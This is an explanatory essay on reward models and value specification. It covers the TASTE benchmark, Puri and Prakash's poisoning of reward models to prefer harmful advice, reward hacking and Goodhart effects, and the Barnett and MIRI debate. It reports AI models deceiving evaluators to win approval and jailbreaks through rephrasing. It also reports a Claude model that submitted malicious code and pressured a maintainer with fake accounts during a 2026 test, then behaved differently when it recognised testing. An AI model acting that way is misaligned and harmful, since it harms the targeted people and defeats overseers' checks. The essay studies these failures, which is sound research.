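Developers would like AI systems to judge AI safety research, where it can take years to learn whether a project was worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of this ability built from the preferences of experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote sets of research proposals, and four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

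Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. Some of the earlier disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from someone misreading a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Estimated agreement was 77% on these pairs and 83% on the 50 where another researcher had scored both proposals.

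The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, even though both were among the strongest models at long practical tasks. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

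With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test can't rank these models reliably. The gap between models and researchers is harder to dismiss, because the calculation above shows that with 77% agreement between people, a model that always gave the common view would score about 87%.

The researchers' preferences may not be the right standard. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that researchers or models had enough resources to reach "a considered opinion". The 53% figure supports this doubt, since a conversation and a confidence check changed the agreement so much, and more time might change it again. The filtering also left the clearest cases, so agreement on everyday research decisions is probably lower than 77%.

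Models do better when a proposal contains a definite mistake. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published papers and made a second version of each with one flaw in its method. To get a pair right, a model had to pick the sound version in both orders. Claude Opus 5 did this for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. A human check suggested that about 86% of the pairs were valid, so invalid pairs may explain some of the errors. The models were very sensitive to the order of the two versions, and they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional.

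### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Estimates can match human verdicts by relying on features that usually accompany good answers. Length is the best-known example. Oprea and Bâra warn that reward models may come to favour longer or more polite answers regardless of content. When they gave their models four extra measurements, including an answer's length and whether it was a refusal, the best result rose to 0.84. The extra measurements evidently help predict what people choose, but a model could reach the same accuracy by evaluating an answer's content or by relying on its length, and the score alone wouldn't show which. A model can also rely on flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025, because people often like answers that agree with them.

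One way to distinguish the two is to compare reasons as well as verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with human preferences that came with written explanations. They split each explanation into separate points, had 19 language models list their reasons before choosing an answer, and measured how many of the human points each model found.

In one of their cases, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. The expert also noted that B had omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but found none of the four, citing instead B's emoji and the fact that B described its own advertisements as "Under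 100 Characters".

Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of the reasons people gave. Even the best models found only about 40% of those reasons. Two careful people can prefer the same answer for different reasons, so the 60% these models missed aren't necessarily errors. The reasons a model lists may also differ from what produced its verdict. The o3-mini case is more telling than the averages, because anyone could exploit a judge that trusts labels by putting a false one on a bad answer.

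Rewarding good reasons seems to help. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on verdicts alone, the models' reasons drifted away from the human ones. When the models were rewarded only for a correct verdict with matching reasons, the share of human points they found rose from 25% to 37%. Their accuracy on two difficult benchmarks was 3 and 7 points higher than after training on verdicts alone. Language models trained with these reward models also wrote better creative pieces.

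A benchmark can miss a much larger fault. Puri and Prakash trained the Skywork reward model further on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. They trained a separate version the same way on 1,000 pairs about finance, then tested both versions on pairs from eight areas, including law, sport and home repairs.

| Reward model | Prefers harmful advice | RewardBench 2, overall | RewardBench 2, safety |
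|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 83.8 | 96.3 |
| After harmful medical pairs | 87.6% | 78.5 | 85.3 |
| After harmful financial pairs | 97.6% | 79.0 | 89.8 |

Both altered models still outscored an unaltered sister model, which got 77.9 overall. Someone who picked the highest scorer of the three on RewardBench 2 would have chosen a reward model that favours harmful advice. A control version, trained on 1,000 medical pairs to prefer the politer of two sound answers, preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of pairs.

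Puri and Prakash deliberately inverted every label, so their experiment is a better guide to sabotage than to ordinary annotation errors. The effect was also weaker on open-ended questions, such as what a user might do when bored, where the altered models preferred the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time. Still, a small set of bad judgments about one subject reversed judgments about subjects that weren't in the set.

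### How a rare error can decide the outcome

Suppose a reward model gives every good answer a score of 1, which is correct. A bad answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1.1. Bad answers make up 0.1% of the data:

average error = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011

Two answers drawn at random are equally good 99.8% of the time, and the reward model correctly ties them. In the other 0.2% of pairs, one answer is bad and the model wrongly scores it higher, so the model is 99.8% accurate. But an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring answer will pick the bad one every time, and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.

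An agent that treats value estimates as rewards can get trapped even when the estimates are correct. Optimising against a reward model can also go wrong when the model has the right target and a small average error. The average weights each answer by how often it appears in the data, but the optimiser selects for the highest score, which may belong to a rare answer that the model scores far too high.

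Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this "error-regret mismatch" and work out when it can happen. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Training data are safe, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if the following holds for every possible reward model r̂ and every policy that is optimal for it:

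if the average of |r̂ − r| / (range of r) is at most ε, then regret is below L

The encouraging theorem is that any data covering every state and action are safe if ε is small enough. Lukas Fluri's online summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (share of the rarest state and action) × L

The example has a single step, so γ is effectively 0, and both ranges are 1. The rarest action has a share of 0.001. To rule out a complete loss (L = 1), the error must stay below 0.001 / √2, or about 0.0007. The reward model starts to fail at an error of 0.001, when the bad answer's score reaches that of the good one, so the condition isn't much stricter than necessary. Fluri and colleagues prove that it is never off by more than a factor of √2.

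The condition is hard to meet because the average error it allows depends on the share of the rarest action. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers. If the rarest has a share of one in a trillion, the average error must be below one in a trillion, which no realistic amount of training would achieve.

The negative theorem fixes a limit ε on the reward model's average error. If some bad policy uses only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data, the data are unsafe. The proof constructs a reward model that gives the highest scores to those states and actions and is correct everywhere else. Because they make up so little of the data, the model's average error stays within ε, even though the bad policy is optimal under it.

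More data won't necessarily help. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies that have no states or actions in common. However the developer distributes the data, the policies' shares can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one policy has a share of 1% or less, which is small enough to cause trouble.

For a chatbot, the bad policies might be different styles of answering a dangerous question. The developer trains the reward model to penalise instructions for building a bomb. But the chatbot can give the same instructions in any language, or with every space replaced by a cat emoji, and the training data can't include many examples of every style. Fluri suggests that this may partly explain why jailbreaks, the tricks that get chatbots to break their rules, are hard to eliminate.

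These theorems show that a harmful reward model can exist within the error limit, but not that training is likely to produce one. Neural networks often generalise better than the worst case, and a reward model that penalises bomb instructions in English and French may well penalise them in Finnish. Fluri calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses, which seems about right. The theorems do show that a developer can't infer a good policy from a low test error without knowing more about how the errors are distributed.

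### What a penalty for change can fix

Developers rarely let an optimiser search freely. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's answers become less like those of the original model. The standard measure of this difference is the KL divergence, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this arrangement has a simple form:

new share of answer y ∝ original share of y × exp(r̂(y) / λ)

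The table applies this formula to the example, with good answers always scoring 1.

| Original share of bad answers | Score of bad answers | λ | Average error | New share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0020 | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.0000027 | 96% |

With λ = 0.1, the penalty almost entirely prevents the original failure. A weaker penalty doesn't, and λ = 0.1 isn't enough when the bad answer's score is 2.

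The last row is the most worrying. The bad answer is a thousand times rarer than before, but its score only has to rise from 2.0 to 2.7 to overcome the penalty, because the required score grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. Its effect on the average error shrinks almost in proportion to its rarity, so a rarer bad answer can do the same damage with an even smaller average error.

Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for training on human feedback with this penalty. If every prompt has some bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give, low error on data from that model doesn't guarantee low regret. This condition probably holds in practice because language models spread their probability so unevenly. They also prove that training with the penalty produces a better policy than the original one if the average error is small enough, but as before, an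 error that small may not be achievable.

Limiting the scores would help more than one might expect from the theorem. If no answer could score more than 1 point above a good one, then with λ = 0.1 an answer that started at one in a million could rise to about 2% at most. But a limit would also prevent the reward model from scoring an unusual answer far above the ordinary ones when it is far better.

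### Overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

An error in the reward model does more damage when the optimiser searches harder. In best-of-N sampling, the optimiser samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With the reward model from the example, it selects a bad answer 1% of the time when N is 10, 10% when N is 100, and 63% when N is 1,000. As N grows, the average score rises but the true reward falls.

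This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect for language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, it roughly followed this curve:

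true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true score declined.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same rise and fall across many small environments and explained it geometrically. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space, and optimising it means moving in that direction until reaching the boundary of the possible policies.

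Suppose a cleaning robot works for six hours. Cleaning a room takes two hours, and hiding the mess takes one. The true reward counts clean rooms, but the estimate counts rooms that look clean. From a standing start, the quickest way to raise the estimate per unit of change is to increase both activities equally:

| Stage | Rooms hidden | Rooms cleaned | Estimate | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
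| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Estimate at its highest | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

While there is time to spare, the estimate and the true reward rise together. Once all six hours are in use, the agent can raise the estimate further only if it stops cleaning one room and hides the mess in two others. Each swap raises the estimate by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to stop training early that provably avoids the decline. In this example, training would stop at two hidden rooms and two clean ones. The robot could have cleaned three rooms, so early stopping avoids the worst result but doesn't reach the best. A developer also has to know roughly how far the estimate might diverge from the true reward. If the estimate were correct, stopping early would reduce reward with no benefit.

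Later work looked for tests that predict how a reward model will perform in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores, by contrast, correlate strongly with later performance. Whether accuracy is a good guide evidently depends on which comparisons the test contains. Overoptimisation can explain why training with an accurate reward model eventually makes a language model worse, but some accurate reward models give poor results from the start.

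### Accurate estimates that teach slowly

Training can't make progress if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a language model's own answers to a prompt.

Suppose a language model usually writes answer A, B or C, each about equally often. The true ranking is A, B, C. Both reward models below give −1 to gibberish, which the language model almost never writes.

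| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Accuracy on the three | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.00007 |
| Less accurate | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.17 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each training step pushes an answer up in proportion to its probability times the gap between its score and the average. For A, the gap is 0.01 with the accurate reward model and 0.5 with the less accurate one. Training with the less accurate model therefore increases the language model's preference for A fifty times as fast, even though that reward model ranks B and C in the wrong order. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by fifty would fix this, but it would also turn the −1 for gibberish into −50. If both models have to use the same range, nearly all of the accurate model's range is taken up by the gap between gibberish, which never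 comes up, and the other answers.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that raising a language model's expected reward by a given amount takes a minimum training time, which grows as the variance of the reward model's scores across the language model's answers shrinks. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores. For a simplified policy, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast if it scores one very good answer far above the rest.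 Which reward model works best can also depend on the language model, because a reward model that separates a weak model's answers widely may give almost identical scores to everything a stronger model writes.

They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. An existing reward model supplied the "true" reward. They trained other reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also designed a perfectly accurate reward model to be poor for training, by keeping the true ranking of answers but shrinking the gaps between their rewards. All the rewards were on the same scale.

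| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

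Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models, including the one with 66.0% accuracy and a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the deliberately bad teacher, and Razin and colleagues point out that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

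Accuracy mattered more as training went on. Gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the language model found answers that scored well but weren't good. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. Razin and colleagues therefore still recommend accurate reward models to protect against this kind of reward hacking. Training with more accurate models also reached a given true reward with less change to the original language model.

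The experiments didn't directly test what people would endorse, because they used a reward model's output as the true reward. But the mathematics applies whatever the true reward is. Even if a reward model ranked every pair of answers exactly as a person would endorse on reflection, its scores could be too close together to train with. Inaccurate estimates can also help training. The critics that barely beat guessing on individual reasoning steps still improved the models that trained with them.

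### Choosing an answer without training on the score

Small gaps between scores do no harm in best-of-N, because it uses the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but the result assumes perfect accuracy on every sampled answer. In the earlier example, the reward model with 99.8% accuracy still led to bad choices when many answers were sampled.

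In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) question the usual approach of first learning a reward and then picking the answer it scores highest. In their model, each answer is either acceptable or not, as when a program passes or fails its tests. The learner sees labelled answers to some prompts and must then choose an acceptable answer from several candidates for a new prompt.

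Suppose readers accept a summary up to some maximum length, which varies by document and can't be predicted from earlier documents. For each document, the language model writes two summaries, one exactly at the limit and one slightly over it. A learned reward that only labels summaries "acceptable" or "unacceptable" will often give both the same label, because the limit is unknown. But anyone who sees the two together can safely choose the shorter one.

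Hanneke and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no method of learning a yes-or-no reward in advance can succeed in every case where success is possible. They instead propose learning only how to compare two answers, then holding a tournament that compares every pair of candidates. If there are B unacceptable candidates and every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer is correct, each acceptable answer wins at least B times. An unacceptable answer can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it wins at most B − 1 times, and the overall winner must be acceptable.

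This affects ordinary reward models less than it might seem, because they give scores on a continuous scale. In the summary example, choosing by a score that fell with length would give the correct answer every time. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning such a score first is always good enough. Their tournament also depends on correct comparisons, so it can't help a developer whose labels came from evaluators the model had misled.

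## Whether knowing what people endorse helps to specify an AI's values

Language models can now predict, in plain words, whether most people would approve of a plan. This ability might make it easier to give an AI good values, or it might have little effect on what the AI does. Researchers have argued about this since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

Suppose a care robot has the job of preventing falls, and it looks after Walter, who is 88 and unsteady on his feet. One way to prevent falls is to tie him to his chair. Three separate achievements bear on what happens next:

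- Representation: the robot's network contains the information that Walter and his family would be appalled.
- Access: a nurse can ask whether the family would accept the plan, and the robot answers no.
- Action: the robot leaves Walter free and walks beside him.

A robot could represent the family's view but give the nurse a false answer, or answer truthfully and then tie Walter up. A robot with no arms would leave him free even if it didn't represent anyone's wishes.

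Value specification means stating or pointing to the values an AI is meant to pursue. Knowledge of what people endorse helps with this if people can access it, because a developer can then make those values the AI's target. Getting the AI to act on them is a separate problem, which researchers call inner alignment.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a much-debated case for optimism. It runs roughly as follows:

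1. When someone asks GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, its verdicts are close to an ordinary person's.
2. Anyone can obtain these verdicts by asking.
3. A function that judges outcomes about as well as a person does is an adequate target for an AI.
4. Early writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, expected such a function to be hard to produce.
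5. Specifying values is therefore easier than they expected, and they should be more hopeful about that part of the problem.

Barnett puts great weight on whether people can access an AI's knowledge of human values. An AI that merely understood those values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas a function that evaluates any outcome could serve as another system's objective. In the comments, he endorsed a rough plan of this kind, in which developers would ask a future model whether outcomes are good, use its answers as a reward model, and train an agent on them. He thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction if someone also solved inner alignment.

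He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people, that alignment as a whole is easy, or that specification is completely solved. He also doesn't claim that MIRI's writers expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, although many of his critics replied as if he had.

Few people dispute that GPT-4's verdicts on everyday questions are reasonable. The *TASTE* test of safety-research judgment showed that specialist questions are harder, even for much newer models.

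### What the early writers expected

In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre. The genie grants the wish in a way that kills her. To capture what the person wanted, the wish would have to mention her life, her health and much else.

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. An AI that earns 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise can always become slightly more certain of success by adding water. This objective leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor.

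Barnett reads both stories as warnings about specification. An early version of Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* supports him, because its abstract warns of a poor fit between what people intend and what they formally specify. But Soares points to a different sentence in the paper's abstract, which warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions still might not act on them.

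Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, connected the two concerns in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). He imagines a simple "seed" AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Its programmers write its objective at the start, when they understand human values imperfectly. The finished AI may understand both those values and the programmers' mistakes perfectly, but it still pursues the objective they wrote.

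Bensinger argues that if we want a seed AI to adopt good values once it is clever enough to know what they are, somebody has to program that instruction too, before the AI can tell what "good values" means. Language models have weakened this argument because they can interpret such an instruction sensibly while people can still correct or retrain them. Developers can therefore use a model's understanding of values while they are still deciding what a more capable system should pursue.

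Yudkowsky acknowledges that he didn't expect GPT-4, and Bensinger has since said that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. Barnett therefore seems right that these writers presented specification as a serious difficulty, though the writers also seem right that they didn't think it was the main one. Soares had long said that most of the problem lies in getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal.

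Barnett's restatement a year later relies less on this history. He recalls that people commonly expected an AI told to make paperclips to do so at any cost. He argues that this picture fits language models badly because they usually act on what a user means. His argument is therefore partly about how models act, and knowing human values doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will act on them.

### Prediction and preference

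Yudkowsky's main reply was that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. He says he never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. Human values are complicated, and he thinks the hard part is getting all of that detail into the AI's preferences. He compares better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful parts but don't bring the machine much closer.

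A commenter on the post suggested replying that if a program can ask GPT what is good, a short instruction is enough to point to roughly human values, and the AI's preferences no longer have to contain every detail of those values. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his position.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered that the length of the pointer matters less than how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose two goals fit the training data equally well, and training favours simpler goals, so that each additional bit needed to pick out a goal halves its chances:

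| | Bits to pick out people's welfare | Bits to pick out people's approval | Odds in favour of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30 | 25 | 2⁵ = 32 to 1 |
| Stronger model | 20 | 15 | 2⁵ = 32 to 1 |

The stronger model can pick out both goals more easily, but its better understanding gives welfare no advantage over approval. Hubinger also worries about AIs that behave well in training only so they can pursue some other long-term goal later. Many goals would lead to this behaviour, so together they might be more likely than the intended one. He didn't claim that language models have such goals.

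The odds in the table hold only while the data fit both goals. Training cases where approval and welfare diverge could outweigh those odds if the feedback favoured welfare, as a few levels with a displaced coin reduced the problem in CoinRun.

Bensinger gave another reason for treating preferences differently from beliefs. He wrote that false beliefs hurt an AI's performance more widely, because an AI that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about other subjects too, but an AI with bad values can still be excellent at astronomy. The pseudonymous commenter 1a3orn objected that training can punish bad behaviour as readily as false beliefs. If half the training examples reward an AI for treating people well, it loses reward whenever it treats them badly.

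In reply, Bensinger imagined developers who want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, but whose AI wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamond is the best way to do that. It would make diamond throughout training and earn full reward. 1a3orn thought that more detailed feedback would correct increasingly subtle mistakes. That seems right for mistakes that show up in behaviour, but feedback cannot distinguish two motives that produce the same behaviour in every training case. It is less clear how often training would produce such a roundabout motive.

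One commenter asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Knowing that the model produces words by prediction doesn't explain what inside it determines which words it predicts. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, agrees with MIRI on the main point but says that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense. He questions whether they care robustly, meaning without competing aims, in new situations, and even when they search much harder for ways to succeed. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks without extra filters.

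### What an agent would learn from the answers

Barnett's plan also requires the agent to learn the right objective from the verdicts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked which of three objectives he had in mind. They agree in ordinary cases but come apart in two unusual ones:

| The agent tries to produce | Does it tamper with the reward model? | Does it write harmful text that fools a working reward model? |
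|---|---|---|
| Whatever the reward model scores highly | Yes, if this raises the score | Yes |
| Whatever a normally working reward model would score highly | No | Yes |
| Outcomes that are good for people | No | No |

Barnett chose the middle objective. Kokotajlo found it interesting but doubted it would be safe. If an agent with this objective read a paper containing a string of text that makes the reward model give harmful advice a top score, it would start using that string, even after training had ended.

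The middle objective is therefore safe only if the reward model has no serious errors that the agent can find, because strong optimisation can exploit even rare errors in an otherwise accurate estimate. Teaching the agent the last objective would avoid this, but the model's verdicts would then be evidence about the target rather than the target itself. The agent would have to care about what the verdicts are evidence of, so the plan would again depend on solving inner alignment.

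### A target that survives optimisation

Soares disputes that human-level verdicts are an adequate target. GPT-4 can correctly answer that a driver with a flat tyre should call an ambulance for a passenger in labour, but Soares thinks the hard part has always been identifying something that remains good when a very powerful AI pursues it as far as it can. He doubts that even a complete record of people's answers to moral dilemmas would contain enough information to identify it.

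Barnett replied that GPT-4 can nearly match whatever ordinary people can do here, and asked for an example of something people could do that upcoming models couldn't. Soares answered that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the AI to what humanity would conclude after much more thought.

An indirect pointer could also refer to a model's picture of people rather than the people themselves, and Soares thinks the results would be much worse. Small errors in how the model simulates human reflection could build up as the reflection continues. If it reproduced each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, only 37% of hundred-step chains would be free of error (0.99¹⁰⁰). People can notice mistakes as they reflect, so the real figure could be higher, but only if the model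 also reproduces that ability.

The two sides are partly talking about different judgements. A typical question to GPT-4 asks roughly whether people would approve of something in a fairly familiar situation. Soares needs the judgements people would endorse after long reflection, about futures that nobody has described. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *AI #33* (2023). He thinks GPT-4 predicts the preferences people would consciously express after limited thought, and that relying on these predictions works well for now but would fail under much stronger optimisation.

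Barnett reasonably counters that it is odd to reject an AI because its moral judgment is only human. Yudkowsky has suggested enhancing human intelligence, or running human minds on computers, before building superhuman AI, and those minds would also start with human moral judgment. The commenter Vaniver replied that even a moral and intelligent person who suddenly became godlike would probably destroy the world. A good neighbour isn't necessarily a good judge or general, and nobody has much experience of being a good "god-emperor".

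Barnett concedes that pushing a human-level specification to extremes could produce strange failures. He thinks superintelligent AI would require further work on scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Millions of human-level AIs with good values could help. He also notes that MIRI's writers recommended starting with AI for limited tasks. Describing an acceptable way to cure cancer, without killing patients or causing other serious side effects, should be easier than describing everything people value.

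Whether human-level verdicts are good enough largely depends on how strongly the first systems would optimize for their objectives. Such verdicts might be good enough for an AI that proposes cancer treatments for doctors to examine, but they are a much riskier target for an AI that redesigns the economy without anyone checking its plans.

Evidence that would settle the matter is hard to find. Soares predicted that upcoming models trained only on pre-1990 text wouldn't invent proposals like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this tests the relevant ability only indirectly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares and complained that critics of the pair's work have no standard argument to answer.

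### Phoning a friend

Bensinger pointed out that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That program would be just as short as one that asks GPT, but nobody thinks it would solve much of the alignment problem, and calling a moral philosopher wouldn't solve it either.

Commenters replied that a phone call fails for reasons that don't apply to a built-in model. The person on the phone lacks the AI's context, couldn't absorb all of it, and is slower and less capable than the AI they are advising. One commenter compared a built-in model to an equally intelligent person "directly plugged into your brain", who can follow each thought and judge where it leads.

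Speed alone makes a large difference, because a model can judge steps in a long task that no human would have time to read. At five seconds each, a million comparisons would take one person almost 1,400 hours.

Only some designs have a built-in judge. If a developer trains an agent against a separate reward model, the agent may become more capable than its judge, and the judge may see only part of what the agent knows. If the agent and judge are the same network, the judge has the agent's context but also makes its mistakes. A care robot that wrongly believes restraints are painless will use this belief both to plan and to judge the plan.

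Bensinger's comparison also counts against the built-in judge, because an agent can receive excellent advice and ignore it. Good verdicts help only if developers train the agent to follow them or build a system that blocks actions the judge rejects.

### Whether the answers are honest

Barnett's argument from access assumes that the model reports its estimate truthfully. Feedback training rewards the answer that people like, which may not be the truthful one. Soares recalls Yudkowsky describing how an AI could tell the two apart by constructing an outcome that looks good to people but isn't, then seeing whether they rate it highly. An AI that did this would learn where winning people's approval requires deceiving them.

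Suppose the care robot has learned that nurses dislike hearing about bruises. It may say that Walter's family would accept a new harness, even though it predicts that they would probably object. The nurse can check by asking them. Nobody can check this way what the family would think after a year of reflection, or about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Developers can train a model to predict what people say because they have records of what people said, but they have no records of considered judgments that nobody has made.

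Answers can also be inconsistent without being strategic. For example, Mazeika and colleagues inferred unequal values for human lives from GPT-4o's forced choices, but the model's answer to a direct question may contradict those values. A developer who wanted to use the model's verdicts as a target would have to decide which way of asking to rely on. The direct answer is more likely to match what people endorse, while the forced choices may better predict how the model trades off outcomes when nobody mentions fairness.

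### The pointers problem

Even an honest AI has to identify what people's words refer to. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people's values are about things in their own model of the world, many of which they never observe directly.

Rosa, for example, wants her grandson Leo, who lives abroad, to be happy. She can't observe his happiness, so she infers it from phone calls. If an AI faked cheerful calls, Rosa would believe that Leo was happy, but she wouldn't have what she wants.

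We can write Rosa's value as U(h), where h is Leo's happiness in her model of the world. The AI has a different model, so it has to find what corresponds to h in its own model. Possible matches include Leo's mood this evening, his satisfaction with his life, and the activity of certain cells in his brain. These usually rise and fall together, so Rosa has never had to choose between them. A powerful AI could make them diverge, for instance by giving Leo a drug that improves his mood every evening while he becomes less satisfied with his life.

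Sometimes nothing corresponds to the person's concept. If Rosa also wants her late husband's ghost to be at peace, and there are no ghosts, no state of the world fits her wish exactly. The AI would have to work out what she would want if she knew this, which requires more than translation.

Wentworth, also commenting on Barnett's post, imagined a machine with unlimited computing power that predicts by simulating the physics of whole universes. Such a machine could predict what Rosa would say about any dilemma. But its simulations might consist entirely of particles, with no separate component for "happiness" that an engineer could make into a goal, so predicting her words perfectly isn't enough to identify what they refer to.

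Language models are probably easier to work with than this machine, because they learn from human writing and so are likely to represent the concepts people use. Some of an AI's concepts may match ours better than others. Any AI that predicts the physical world well will probably have something like the concept of an electron. It is less likely to share our idea of what is easy to understand, since that depends on human minds. Many of the things people value, such as dignity and friendship, also depend on human minds.

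### Evidence from recent models

A test in July 2026 showed a gap between judgment and action. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

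*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a later replay of the scenario. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. But telling it during the task that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. The model could often give the verdict that people would endorse, and people could get that verdict from it, but the verdict didn't reliably control what the model did.

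This is strong evidence against assuming that good answers lead to good behaviour. Why the model attacked is less clear. It may not have believed that the person was real, or it may have been concerned but given the task more weight. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may depend on their recognising the test.

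The result also suggests a use for Barnett's function. If a model labels an attack harmful in a separate conversation, a developer can ask for that label before each risky action and block the actions labeled harmful, even if the label alone would not stop the model from acting. This check would miss many attacks, because models label them harmful often but not always. A model might also start answering differently if it learned that its answers blocked its actions.

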